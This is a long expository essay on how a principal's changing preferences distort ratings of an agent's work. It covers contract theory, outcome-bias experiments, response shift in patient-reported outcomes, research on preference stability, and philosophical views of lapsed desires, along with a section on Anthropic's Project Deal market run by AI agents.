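Preference change also affects a common way of saving money on checks. Holmstrom notes that principals often investigate only when a result is bad enough. In the hundred agreements with stable preferences, an auditor who investigated every low rating would make 32 inspections and find 16 of the 20 breaches. If half the beneficiaries changed and rated at random, she would make 41 inspections and find 13. If that half instead swapped their rates of low ratings for breached and kept agreements, she would make 50 inspections and find 10, as many as she could expect to find by picking 50 agreements at random.

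### When the rating decides the pay

So far the raters have been honest. But if Mara can keep Tom's last $2,000 by saying she is dissatisfied, she has a reason to say so even if she is satisfied, and no court can verify what she thinks. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) extended the principal-agent model to such evaluations.

One way to keep Mara honest is to make her pay the $2,000 whatever rating she gives. If she rates the work highly, Tom gets the money, and if she doesn't, it goes to a third party whom neither of them cares about. Mara then gains nothing by lying, and Tom still has a reason to work. However, every honest low rating costs the two of them $2,000.

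*A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay* (MacLeod, 1999) describes a contract that uses the agent's opinion as well as the principal's. Tom gets a bonus whenever Mara judges his work acceptable. If she judges it poor and he disagrees, she pays a penalty. The penalty can't go to Tom, or he would dispute every bad review. In the version summarised in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022), the worker's pay depends only on the firm's report, so Tom would have no financial reason to lie about his own opinion.

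Some arithmetic shows why disagreement is costly under such a contract. Suppose that Mara and Tom each form a private opinion of the work, and that whatever one of them thinks, there is a 90% chance that the other thinks the same. If Mara falsely calls good work poor, she saves the $2,000 bonus but has a 90% chance of paying the penalty. To deter her, the penalty must be at least

$2,000 / 0.9 = $2,222.

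When Mara thinks the work is poor, Tom will disagree 10% of the time, so an honest low rating costs her $222 on average. If the chance of agreement were only 60%, the penalty would have to rise to $3,333, because a false report would be less likely to trigger it. Tom would also dispute 40% of her honest low ratings, so each one would cost her $1,333 on average. Neither of them gets this money. MacLeod finds more generally that the relationship becomes more efficient as the two evaluations become more closely correlated.

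Few employers literally burn money after a disputed appraisal, and economists often treat the penalty as a stand-in for conflict, such as a resentful worker doing less the following year.

Preference change makes honest disagreement more likely. Tom compares the cabin with the one Mara ordered, and Mara compares it with the one she wants now. The sums above don't depend on why two people disagree, so the penalty would have to rise even though Tom has done nothing wrong.

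MacLeod also finds that pay should vary less with performance under subjective evaluation than it would if a court could verify the measure. This seems sensible when the measure is doubtful, though it also gives the agent less reason to work hard. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, show that when the agent dislikes risk, the best contract ties his pay to the principal's signal alone if her information is more precise than his. Mara might meet that condition in the first year. By the fifth year, her impression of the cabin reflects both Tom's work and her new tastes, while Tom still knows what work he did on the gutters.

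Tom's pay could also depend on his own account, but that would give him a reason to slant it in his favor. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, study contracts in which both sides' information affects the agent's pay. They find such contracts significantly more complex to design for experts such as physicians and financial advisers.

### Outcome bias

Ratings can also mislead because people blame agents for bad luck. Trust law requires courts to judge a trustee without hindsight, but a beneficiary filling in a rating form receives no such instruction and might not be able to follow one.

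Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything relevant that the decision maker knew. The condition matters because outcomes are often fair evidence of how well someone decided. If Mara knows only that the roof leaks, she has some reason to suspect that Tom chose the shingles carelessly. But if she has also read the surveyor's report that Tom relied on and knows the odds of a freak frost, the leak shouldn't change her opinion of his choice.

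In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

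Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight wrongly said that they had not taken outcomes into account.

Another experiment used gambles, so participants could not suspect that a doctor knew more than the description included. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he turned it down. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Mara may do something similar when she compares her sound, plain cabin with the modernised one she might have had.

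The experiment closest to delegation involved 111 students in a class on decision-making. Each imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the next card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mix. After hearing about two draws, the students said whether they would let the classmate choose for them again. When the classmate had started with the mystery deck and won both times, 13 students became more willing to delegate and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

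In all these cases the classmate switched decks after the first draw. A red card from the mystery deck was a good reason to stay with it, and a black card was a good reason to switch. So the students rewarded the classmate who had made the worse choice by switching after a red card.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The effect looks solid, but the claim that people violate their own standards applies to only a small minority of this sample. Many people may use "good decision" to mean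 a decision that worked.

Baron and Hershey also admit that participants may not have believed they had all the relevant information. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, gave participants less reason for doubt by letting them see the agent's effort directly and by using real money. In the first wave of their study, 266 students in Arkansas and California played as principals or agents over 13 rounds, with new partners each time. The agent could pay to make the principal more likely to win a prize, and chance then determined whether she won. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had paid and could spend some of her own money to punish him.

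Principals could see how much effort agents made, but they punished bad luck as severely as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When Brownback and Kuhn hid the result until after the decision to punish, punishments became twice as responsive to effort.

Holmstrom's theorem would not predict this. In his model, once the principal can see the agent's effort, a signal about luck is useless but harmless, because an ideal principal ignores it. Real principals apparently found it hard to ignore. Nearly 90% chose to look at the result before deciding on a punishment when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look.

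The agents seemed to understand this better than the principals did. When agents could force a principal to see the result early, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad luck, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal it.

Third parties with no stake in the prize punished bad luck as heavily as the principals had. Other third parties saw one of an agent's rounds and guessed how hard he had worked across all of them. An unlucky result lowered their guesses as much as a drop in effort of a quarter of a standard deviation did. This suggests that disappointment isn't the only cause, and that people partly mistake luck for character. If Mara asked a neighbour to rate Tom, her change of taste would no longer affect the rating, but the frost still could.

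Outcome bias can also change what agents do. The economist Loewenfeld describes a model in which this bias can lead principals to reward the action they like least, if that action is the most likely to pay more than the alternatives. Suppose the payoffs depend on the throw of a three-sided die. Option A pays $10, $20 or $30 on sides one, two and three, and option B pays $20, $30 or nothing. A is better, because both options have the same chances of paying $20 and $30, but A's other payoff is $10 and B's is nothing. Yet B pays more than A on two of the three sides, so an agent who expects his principal to compare his result with what the other option would have paid might choose B.

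### Project Deal

An experiment with AI agents allows a more direct comparison between ratings and the quality of the service. *Project Deal* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a week-long market in which its Claude models traded belongings for 69 of its employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

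Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later exchanged the goods in person.

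People completed about two more deals when Opus, the stronger model, represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be somewhat overstated, because the agents chose which deals to make.

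The participants' ratings barely reflected this. Anthropic asked them how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.217 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run (p = 0.345).

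Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings fit that conclusion, although an average near 4 could also come from deals that people thought unfair in opposite directions. The satisfaction scores and the rankings both leaned towards Opus, but the sample was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the ranking to be statistically significant by the usual test. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey, and all of them worked for Anthropic, whose models they were rating.

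A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may be content if he never learns that he could have had $65, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because the survey showed participants the results of all four runs. Perhaps they didn't care much about a couple of dollars, or cared more about which items they got. One employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste but was probably not much use to him.

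Still, the experiment gives reason for caution about relying on ratings over longer periods. Participants rated ordinary purchases soon after stating what they wanted, so their preferences had little time to change, yet their ratings were at best weak evidence of which agent had served them better.

The experiment also suggests that an outcome may not reveal whether an agent followed its instructions. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively and others asked them to be nice. Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap came from their higher asking prices, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of the instruction after accounting for those prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring their instructions, and one agent haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy because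 its user had asked for that. If tough and friendly bargaining lead to much the same prices, a participant can't tell from the price how her agent bargained and would have to read the messages.

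## Why can a rating change when the outcome has not?

Tom kept the cabin sound and plain for five years, yet Mara's score for it fell from 8 to 4. Health researchers face a similar puzzle, often in the opposite direction. People with life-threatening diseases sometimes report stable or improving quality of life. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), such reports suggest that new experiences change how patients understand the same questions. Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in a person's self-rating caused by changed standards, priorities or concepts.

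The term "response shift" dates from 1979, when Howard and his colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suggested that the programme had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic. A man who gave himself a 3 for dogmatism because he never shouted at anyone might give himself a 5 once he noticed how rarely he changed his mind.

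### Standards, priorities and concepts

In 1999, the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined this idea with earlier work on organisations and divided response shift into three parts.

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard of measurement. In an example from Vanier and colleagues, a patient rates his back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. He then has an attack of renal colic, which is far worse than anything he had imagined, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. Mara would be recalibrating if she spent a week in a friend's much finer lodge and came home with a new idea of what deserves a 10. Her score for her own cabin might then drop to 4, though recalibration alone can't explain why her score for a modernised one rose.

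Reprioritisation is a change in how much the different parts of the thing matter. After a car crash that leaves someone with a permanent disability, friendships may come to matter more to her quality of life than physical functioning does. Suppose Mara judges cabins on atmosphere and comfort, and divides 100 points between them according to their importance. She gives the plain cabin 9 for atmosphere and 4 for comfort, and a modernised one 1.5 for atmosphere and 9 for comfort. At the signing, she puts 80 points on atmosphere and 20 on comfort:

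Plain: (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 4) = 8

Modernised: (0.8 × 1.5) + (0.2 × 9) = 3

Five years later, she puts all 100 points on comfort, so the plain cabin scores 4 and the modernised one 9. The change in weighting explains all four of her ratings, even though she still finds each cabin as atmospheric and as comfortable as she did before.

Reconceptualisation is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. Someone who thought of exhaustion as physical may start to count it as part of mental health after going through depression. When Mara hired Tom, she may have thought of a good cabin as a dry place to be alone. If she now thinks of it as a place where her elderly mother can stay safely, she is judging his work by a standard she didn't have then.

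Recalibration doesn't change Mara's preferences, but reprioritisation may. She may now want comfort more for its own sake, or she may have hurt her back and need a warmer bedroom, as anyone with that injury would.

### The then-test

Howard's team also proposed a way to detect a changed standard. After people rate how things are now, a researcher asks them to rate again how things were at the start, which is called the then-test. Since people give both ratings in one sitting, they presumably use the same standard for both. The current rating minus the then-test rating should therefore measure how much the thing itself has changed, and the then-test rating minus the original one should measure how far the standard has moved.

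Mara rated the cabin 8 at the start and rates it 4 now. If she says that by her current standards it was already a 4 when Tom took over, the cabin has not worsened, and the four-point drop comes entirely from the change in her standards. Other answers would divide the drop differently between the cabin and her standards.

| Mara's rating of the original cabin by today's standards | Change in the cabin | Change in her standard |
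|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | −4 | 0 |

This is much more useful to Tom than a 4 alone. An answer of 8 would be a reason to inspect his work, while an answer of 4 suggests that he kept the cabin as it was.

But a change in Mara's "standard" could mean that she has become stricter or that her priorities have changed. She will give the original cabin a 4 if she has become twice as hard to please and halves every score, but also if she has moved all her points to comfort. The then-test can't distinguish these cases. An assessor could do so by also asking her to score a modernised cabin, which should get about 1.5 if she has only become stricter and 9 if her priorities have changed. The second score still wouldn't separate new priorities from new information, because Mara might also give the original cabin a 4 and a modernised one a 9 if she has learned that oil lamps were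 always a fire hazard.

### Can people re-rate the past?

The then-test also depends on memory. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, examined what people think about when they take one. They asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while answering seven questions about their quality of life, once around the start of radiotherapy and again at the end, usually about six weeks later. The second time, the patients also answered the questions as a then-test, after the interviewer helped them recall the earlier date.

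If the then-test works, patients who answer about "now" and "then" in one sitting should reason in much the same way about both. The researchers compared five steps in the patients' reasoning, including what they took the question to mean and what they compared themselves with. Across all patients and questions, the reasoning differed in 401 of 701 comparisons between the "now" and "then" answers, and in 382 of 701 between the original answers and the "now" answers given weeks later. Asking both questions together had not made the reasoning more alike. One woman said she was "a little" tired both times, but she meant a loss of energy in one answer and being out of balance in the other.

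Patients also often thought about the wrong period. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described the patient's condition in a similar way. In 57 answers, both the period and the description were different. A 78-year-old man, asked about the week before his first interview, described his life before he was diagnosed with cancer. This was a small study of people going through a frightening treatment, but they had help and were recalling events from only six weeks earlier, while Mara would have to recall events from five years earlier.

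According to what psychologists call the implicit theory of change, people who can't remember the past may infer it from the present and their beliefs about whether things have changed. If Mara believes that her taste in cabins never changes, she will infer that she always found the place a bit grim and give it a 4. The assessor would then mistake her inference for a memory.

When people rate their past differently than they did at the time, it is hard to tell whether their standards have changed or their memory is wrong. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) uses a long-running American survey in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart. The average was 7.91 on the first occasion and 7.98 on the second. On the second occasion, participants also rated their lives as they had been ten years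 earlier, giving an average of 7.45. If this rating works as a then-test, their lives had improved by about half a point and their standards had become stricter by about the same amount. But the averages would look the same if participants had simply remembered the past as worse than it was. Younger and middle-aged people rated their past too low on average, while older people were more accurate. Harris and Busseri suggest that people may belittle their former lives to feel better about their present ones.

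*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a 2010 study of older hospital patients, tried to adjust the then-test for recall errors. But *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of people who had knee ligament surgery, reports that researchers still have no valid way to separate recall errors from recalibration. The 2026 study counted a shift as meaningful only if it covered at least 10% of the scale, which excludes small recall errors but not large ones.

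*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a 2023 review, describes one method that doesn't rely on memory. In a questionnaire, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. Repeating the questionnaire can show whether a patient's priorities have changed, because the earlier weights are on record. It can't detect recalibration unless researchers combine it with something like the then-test. Mara could have completed the questionnaire in a few minutes at the signing.

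Researchers can also interview people about their answers. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of interview studies, includes one in which researchers inferred reprioritisation from two patients who valued things differently at 6 and 24 weeks. But some patients in that study forgot to mention changes, and many said little or used different words for the same problem at different times, so a researcher could easily mistake the different wording for a new concept.

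### How often do preferences change?

How much this matters depends on how often people's preferences change between an agreement and a rating. Some of the best evidence comes from end-of-life care, because doctors may have to act on wishes that a patient recorded long before. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) covers 59 studies in which people were asked about their wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illnesses, and preferences to refuse treatments were generally more stable than preferences to receive them. The review gives no overall rate of change because the studies differed too much in their questions, follow-up times and definitions of stability.

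*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and, unlike the earlier reviews, concluded that these preferences are unstable. The studies asked patients about their wishes between two and seven times, over periods ranging from a single session to six years. In 10 of the 25, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. According to the review, the earlier reviews relied on studies that assessed patients only twice, a short time apart.

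The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes even once, so a study that asks more often has more chances to catch her. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a patient's answer differs from her previous one. A study that asks twice will find that 15% of patients changed. A study that asks seven times makes six comparisons, and if these are independent it will find that

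1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

changed at least once. In the better-quality studies in the review, each additional assessment was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The authors take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic, but some of it could be inconsistent answering. They also used the highest figure whenever a study reported several, which pushes the rates up.

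Comparing an agreement with one later rating is like surveying patients only twice. A patient who changed her mind and then changed it back would look stable. In the 2025 review, the study closest in length to Mara's five years surveyed patients twice over six years, and fewer than a quarter had changed their goals. Half the beneficiaries in the hundred agreements considered earlier changed their preferences, which looks high for a comparison between two points in time.

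These studies also do not separate changes in preference from learning. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch towards aggressive treatment. Some of them may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as more time with their families, and been mistaken about which treatment would provide it. A taste for lamplight may also be more or less stable than a wish to avoid a ventilator, so the rates are not a reliable guide to how often preferences about cabins change.

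### Do people expect to change?

If people could predict how their preferences would change, they could allow for it when making an agreement. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people consistently expect too little change. The study surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. For personality, values and preferences, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported.

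In the study of preferences, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. They then said whether each had been different ten years earlier or would be different ten years later. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but $80 for a concert in the coming week by their favourite band of ten years ago. Mara did something similar when she paid $10,000 for five years of a plain cabin.

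Jarrett (2013) points out an obvious weakness of this design in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so the older participants might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out for personality by using an American survey that had measured the same people twice, which Harris and Busseri later used too. On an index where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The French website's visitors scored 0.51 for the change they remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted. That suggests the visitors remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the two groups answered different questionnaires, so the match between 0.51 and 0.52 is weaker evidence than it looks.

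Jarrett also objects to the concert study. People know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums, and they may have seen it many times since. They don't know whether their current favourite will make bad albums in the next ten years, or how often they will see it. The lower price for the old band therefore needn't reflect a failure to foresee a change of taste.

A further objection, which Berreby attributes to Ellenberg, is that someone can expect to change a lot and still be right to answer "the same" to every specific question. Suppose each of a woman's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. "The same" is the best guess for each one, so she predicts no changes. Yet on average two of the five will change, and if they change independently, the chance that at least one does is

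1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%.

People in the preferences study originally chose from four options, ranging from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers later reduced to two. The difference between predictions and reports was smaller on the four-point scale, but still statistically significant. The researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what way, and again people predicted less change than others reported. Ellenberg's objection probably explains part of the effect, but it doesn't apply to the question about change "as a person".

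Following the same people over time is a better test. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students' personality, values and quiz performance changed more than they had predicted or later remembered. Those who got worse made the biggest mistakes. On one 100-point personality measure, students whose scores fell had expected to gain 3.6 points but lost 12.3, while those whose scores rose had expected to gain 7.7 and gained 13.1.

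Some of this gap may come from measurement error. A student who predicts her future score just after giving her present one tends to carry over any quirk in her first answer. When she answers again months later, she makes new random errors, and a measure of absolute change counts each one as a change in her. This would fit one of the exceptions to the general pattern, a ten-item personality test that gave more consistent results over two weeks than the five-item test did.

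Findings on whether people underestimate changes in their life satisfaction depend on the measure used. Harris and Busseri found that only 36% of their 2,390 adults had underestimated how much their life satisfaction ratings would change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had overestimated it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared average satisfaction to the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper, which barely changes even though every lift is moving.

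Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* that the direction of change also matters. If direction is ignored, people slightly underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change, expecting an average of 0.82 points when the actual average was 0.97. If direction is counted, people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and people in their seventies expected too much decline. Both analyses are correct. The size of the change probably matters more to someone drawing up a long agreement, since a shift in either direction can make the terms suit the person less well. But life satisfaction isn't a preference, and a gap of 0.15 points is small on an eleven-point scale.

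### Adaptation

Mara's score could also have fallen because she got used to the cabin. This is hedonic adaptation, the fading of a good or bad feeling while its cause stays the same. She may have been delighted to read by lamplight in her first summer and hardly noticed the lamp by her fifth. Adaptation would reduce how much she enjoys the cabin, whereas recalibration would lower only the number she gives it.

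Most research on adaptation concerns illness and disability, where adaptation tends to raise ratings. In 1999, Albrecht and Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. People without disabilities tend to expect much worse, a mismatch researchers call the disability paradox. Researchers disagree about whether people with disabilities are mistaken, outsiders are mistaken, or people with disabilities have come to care about different things.

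On one view, patients only use the scale differently. People tend to judge their health against that of others their age, and they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this affects some ratings, but concludes from earlier research that it can't be the main reason for the gap. The paper also describes the focusing illusion, in which healthy people imagining paralysis think about the wheelchair and forget about the meals, jokes and television programmes that would be much the same. Healthy people also underestimate how far people adapt.

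Patients can make forecasting mistakes too, though these are hard to identify. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* discusses patients recovering from surgery who had expected their quality of life to improve more than their later ratings showed. They may have been too optimistic, or they may have improved as much as they expected but become stricter raters, in which case their ratings would understate the improvement.

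Some evidence suggests that priorities differ as well. In *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions*, a 2021 study, people with and without disabilities both ranked independence and control as most important, but those with disabilities gave relatively more weight to safety, self-care and dignity. The study compared different people, not the same people before and after becoming disabled, so it can't show that disability changed anyone's priorities. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with the paralysing disease ALS, questions whether patients weigh the good against the bad at all. It found that people treated their impairments as facts of life and answered questions about quality by describing the good things they still experienced.

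Whether adaptation makes a rating wrong depends on what the rating should measure. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any change in a score that isn't fully explained by a change in the thing being measured. A higher score from someone who has stopped caring about walking is an error if the hospital wants to know how far she can walk, but if it wants to know how good her life is by her own standards, her new priorities should count. Critics can object that some adaptation consists of denial, or of adaptive preferences (wants that have shrunk to fit the available options). But a person who has found new friends and interests since her accident has made a real gain, and it would be odd to adjust her score to remove it.

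The same applies to Mara's 4. It may accurately measure how much she likes the cabin now, but it is a badly distorted measure of the cabin's condition. Her 9 for a modernised cabin is more doubtful, because she has never experienced the cabin that way. Like a healthy person imagining life in a wheelchair, she may be thinking about the light switches and forgetting that most of a weekend there would be the same without them. If Tom had wired the cabin in the first year, she might have been used to the switches by the fifth and given it a 6.

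## Which preferences should count: those at the agreement, at delivery or at the time of rating?

So far, Tom's instructions have been to keep the cabin without electricity. Suppose instead that Mara pays him the $10,000 to look after the cabin for five years and make whatever improvements he thinks best for her. In the first month a roofer has the walls open, so an electrician could wire the place cheaply. Mara's score for a plain cabin still falls from 8 to 4, and her score for a modernised one still rises from 3 to 9. The agreement doesn't settle whether Tom should go by her earlier scores or her later ones.

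Philosophers who hold desire-based theories of welfare have to decide whether getting something benefits a person who stopped wanting it beforehand, or who starts wanting it only afterwards. They mostly discuss people choosing for themselves, but someone choosing for another person faces the same problem and must also decide what he owes her.

### Wants that have lapsed

Some desires no longer need to be satisfied once a person loses them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to then. He calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. If Mara wanted a plain cabin only for as long as she enjoyed plain cabins, her 8 stops mattering once her tastes change.

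Other desires don't depend on our still having them when they are fulfilled. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly hoping that she succeeds, while knowing that the hope won't last. Wishes about what happens after we die can't depend on our still having them either. Suppose a man works for fifty years to save Venice, and a flood destroys the city after he dies. Parfit thinks one can defend either claiming or denying that the man's life went less well than people had believed, because his work was in vain. If the claim is right, an earlier desire can affect how well someone's life went even though he never feels the disappointment.

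In Parfit's next version of the case, the man lives, but a new passion replaces his interest in Venice. For fifty years he has paid into a fund for the city, and his two strongest desires have been that Venice survive and that he be one of its saviours. He would have said that he wanted both to happen even if he later stopped caring. If it doesn't matter when he has a desire, and strong desires count for more the longer he has them, fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again.

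Parfit's other example is closer to Mara's case. From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He still thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever, but he has no desire to write any. Most people, he says, would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

These cases are part of an argument against the theory that a rational person pursues her own interests with equal concern for every part of her life. A defender of that theory can accept that the former poet should be writing, or say that past desires don't count. But if it matters that one desire is past, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter that another is in the future. Bricker (1980) views the whole-life ideal more favorably in *Prudence*, describing a prudent person as someone who always acts to best coordinate and satisfy the desires of her whole life, including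 past ones.

Parfit accepts the objection that, in most cases, people may ignore a past desire if they have come to reject the ideal behind it, but he points out that the same reasoning applies to future desires. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit makes an exception for changes that a person regards as corruption. He mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works, and who would do better to trust their earlier judgment.

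So it matters why Mara's scores changed. If she once thought a cabin should be an escape from machinery and now regards that as snobbery, her 8 rests on an ideal she rejects. If she thinks she has simply grown lazy and ought to be ashamed of it, there is a stronger case for counting her 8. If her tastes have drifted without any change in what she thinks worthwhile, she is like the former poet, and the fact that she once wanted the plain cabin probably does little to make it good for her in year five.

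This last judgment is widespread but disputed. *Past Desires and Well-being*, the abstract of a talk, argues that anyone who ties welfare to desires must deny that fulfilling a lapsed desire benefits a person. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's argument that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

### Wants held while living with the outcome

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives an example of a lapsed desire. At 21, Gary loves Japanese culture, wants to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of a posting there. By his late twenties he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the country. When he is 30, the company sends him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks that living there does not, in itself, make Gary any better off. One explanation is concurrentism, the view that a person benefits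 from something only if she wants it while she has it.

Concurrentism is partly a response to the philosopher Richard Brandt. He had defended a desire-based theory of welfare in 1979, but in an essay for the 1982 collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* he concluded that no such theory could deal with unstable desires. Heathwood illustrates the objection with a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life. A week before the party, his tastes change and he wants easy listening. An instruction to maximise the fulfilment of his desires is clear only if that fulfilment can be totalled. Adding up the years of wanting favours rock and roll, even though he would rather hear easy listening at the party. Counting only his current desires avoids that result, but would also let him ignore desires he knows he will have next year.

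Looking for agreement between different times doesn't always produce an answer either. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, tests the rule that one period of a person's life is better for her than another if she prefers it during both periods. Imagine a woman with these rankings:

| When she is asked | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | Old age | Youth | Middle age |
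| Middle age | Youth | Middle age | Old age |
| Old age | Middle age | Old age | Youth |

In both youth and middle age, she ranks youth above middle age. In both middle age and old age, she ranks middle age above old age. In both old age and youth, she ranks old age above youth. By the rule, youth is then better than middle age, middle age is better than old age, and old age is better than youth, so no period is best.

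In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. He argues that what counts is how she feels about a life when she is actually leading it, not how she would have felt about a life she never leads.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, scores lives in cases like this, with positive numbers for those a person favours and negative numbers for those she dislikes. Suppose that if she marries, she will score marriage −2 and single life 0, and that if she stays single, she will score marriage 8 and single life 6. Either way, she will prefer the life she didn't choose. The 0 and the 8 are scores for lives she would not be leading, so she should compare the −2 with the 6 and stay single.

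This answer is harder to accept in a version of the example where, if she marries, she will score marriage 0 and single life −2. She would then prefer marriage whether or not she married, and most people would conclude that marriage is better for her. Yet she would be indifferent to marriage while married and would like single life while single. Bykvist shows that the two ways of judging contradict each other here, and he gives up the principle that such a steady preference determines which life is better.

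His 2022 paper applies the same idea to times within one life. How good a period is for someone depends on how much she favours it during that period. He calls this constraint diagonalism because the relevant scores lie on the diagonal of a grid. His main argument is that a period can hardly be good for someone while she lives through it if she is indifferent to it then. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses the same grid to argue against diagonalism.

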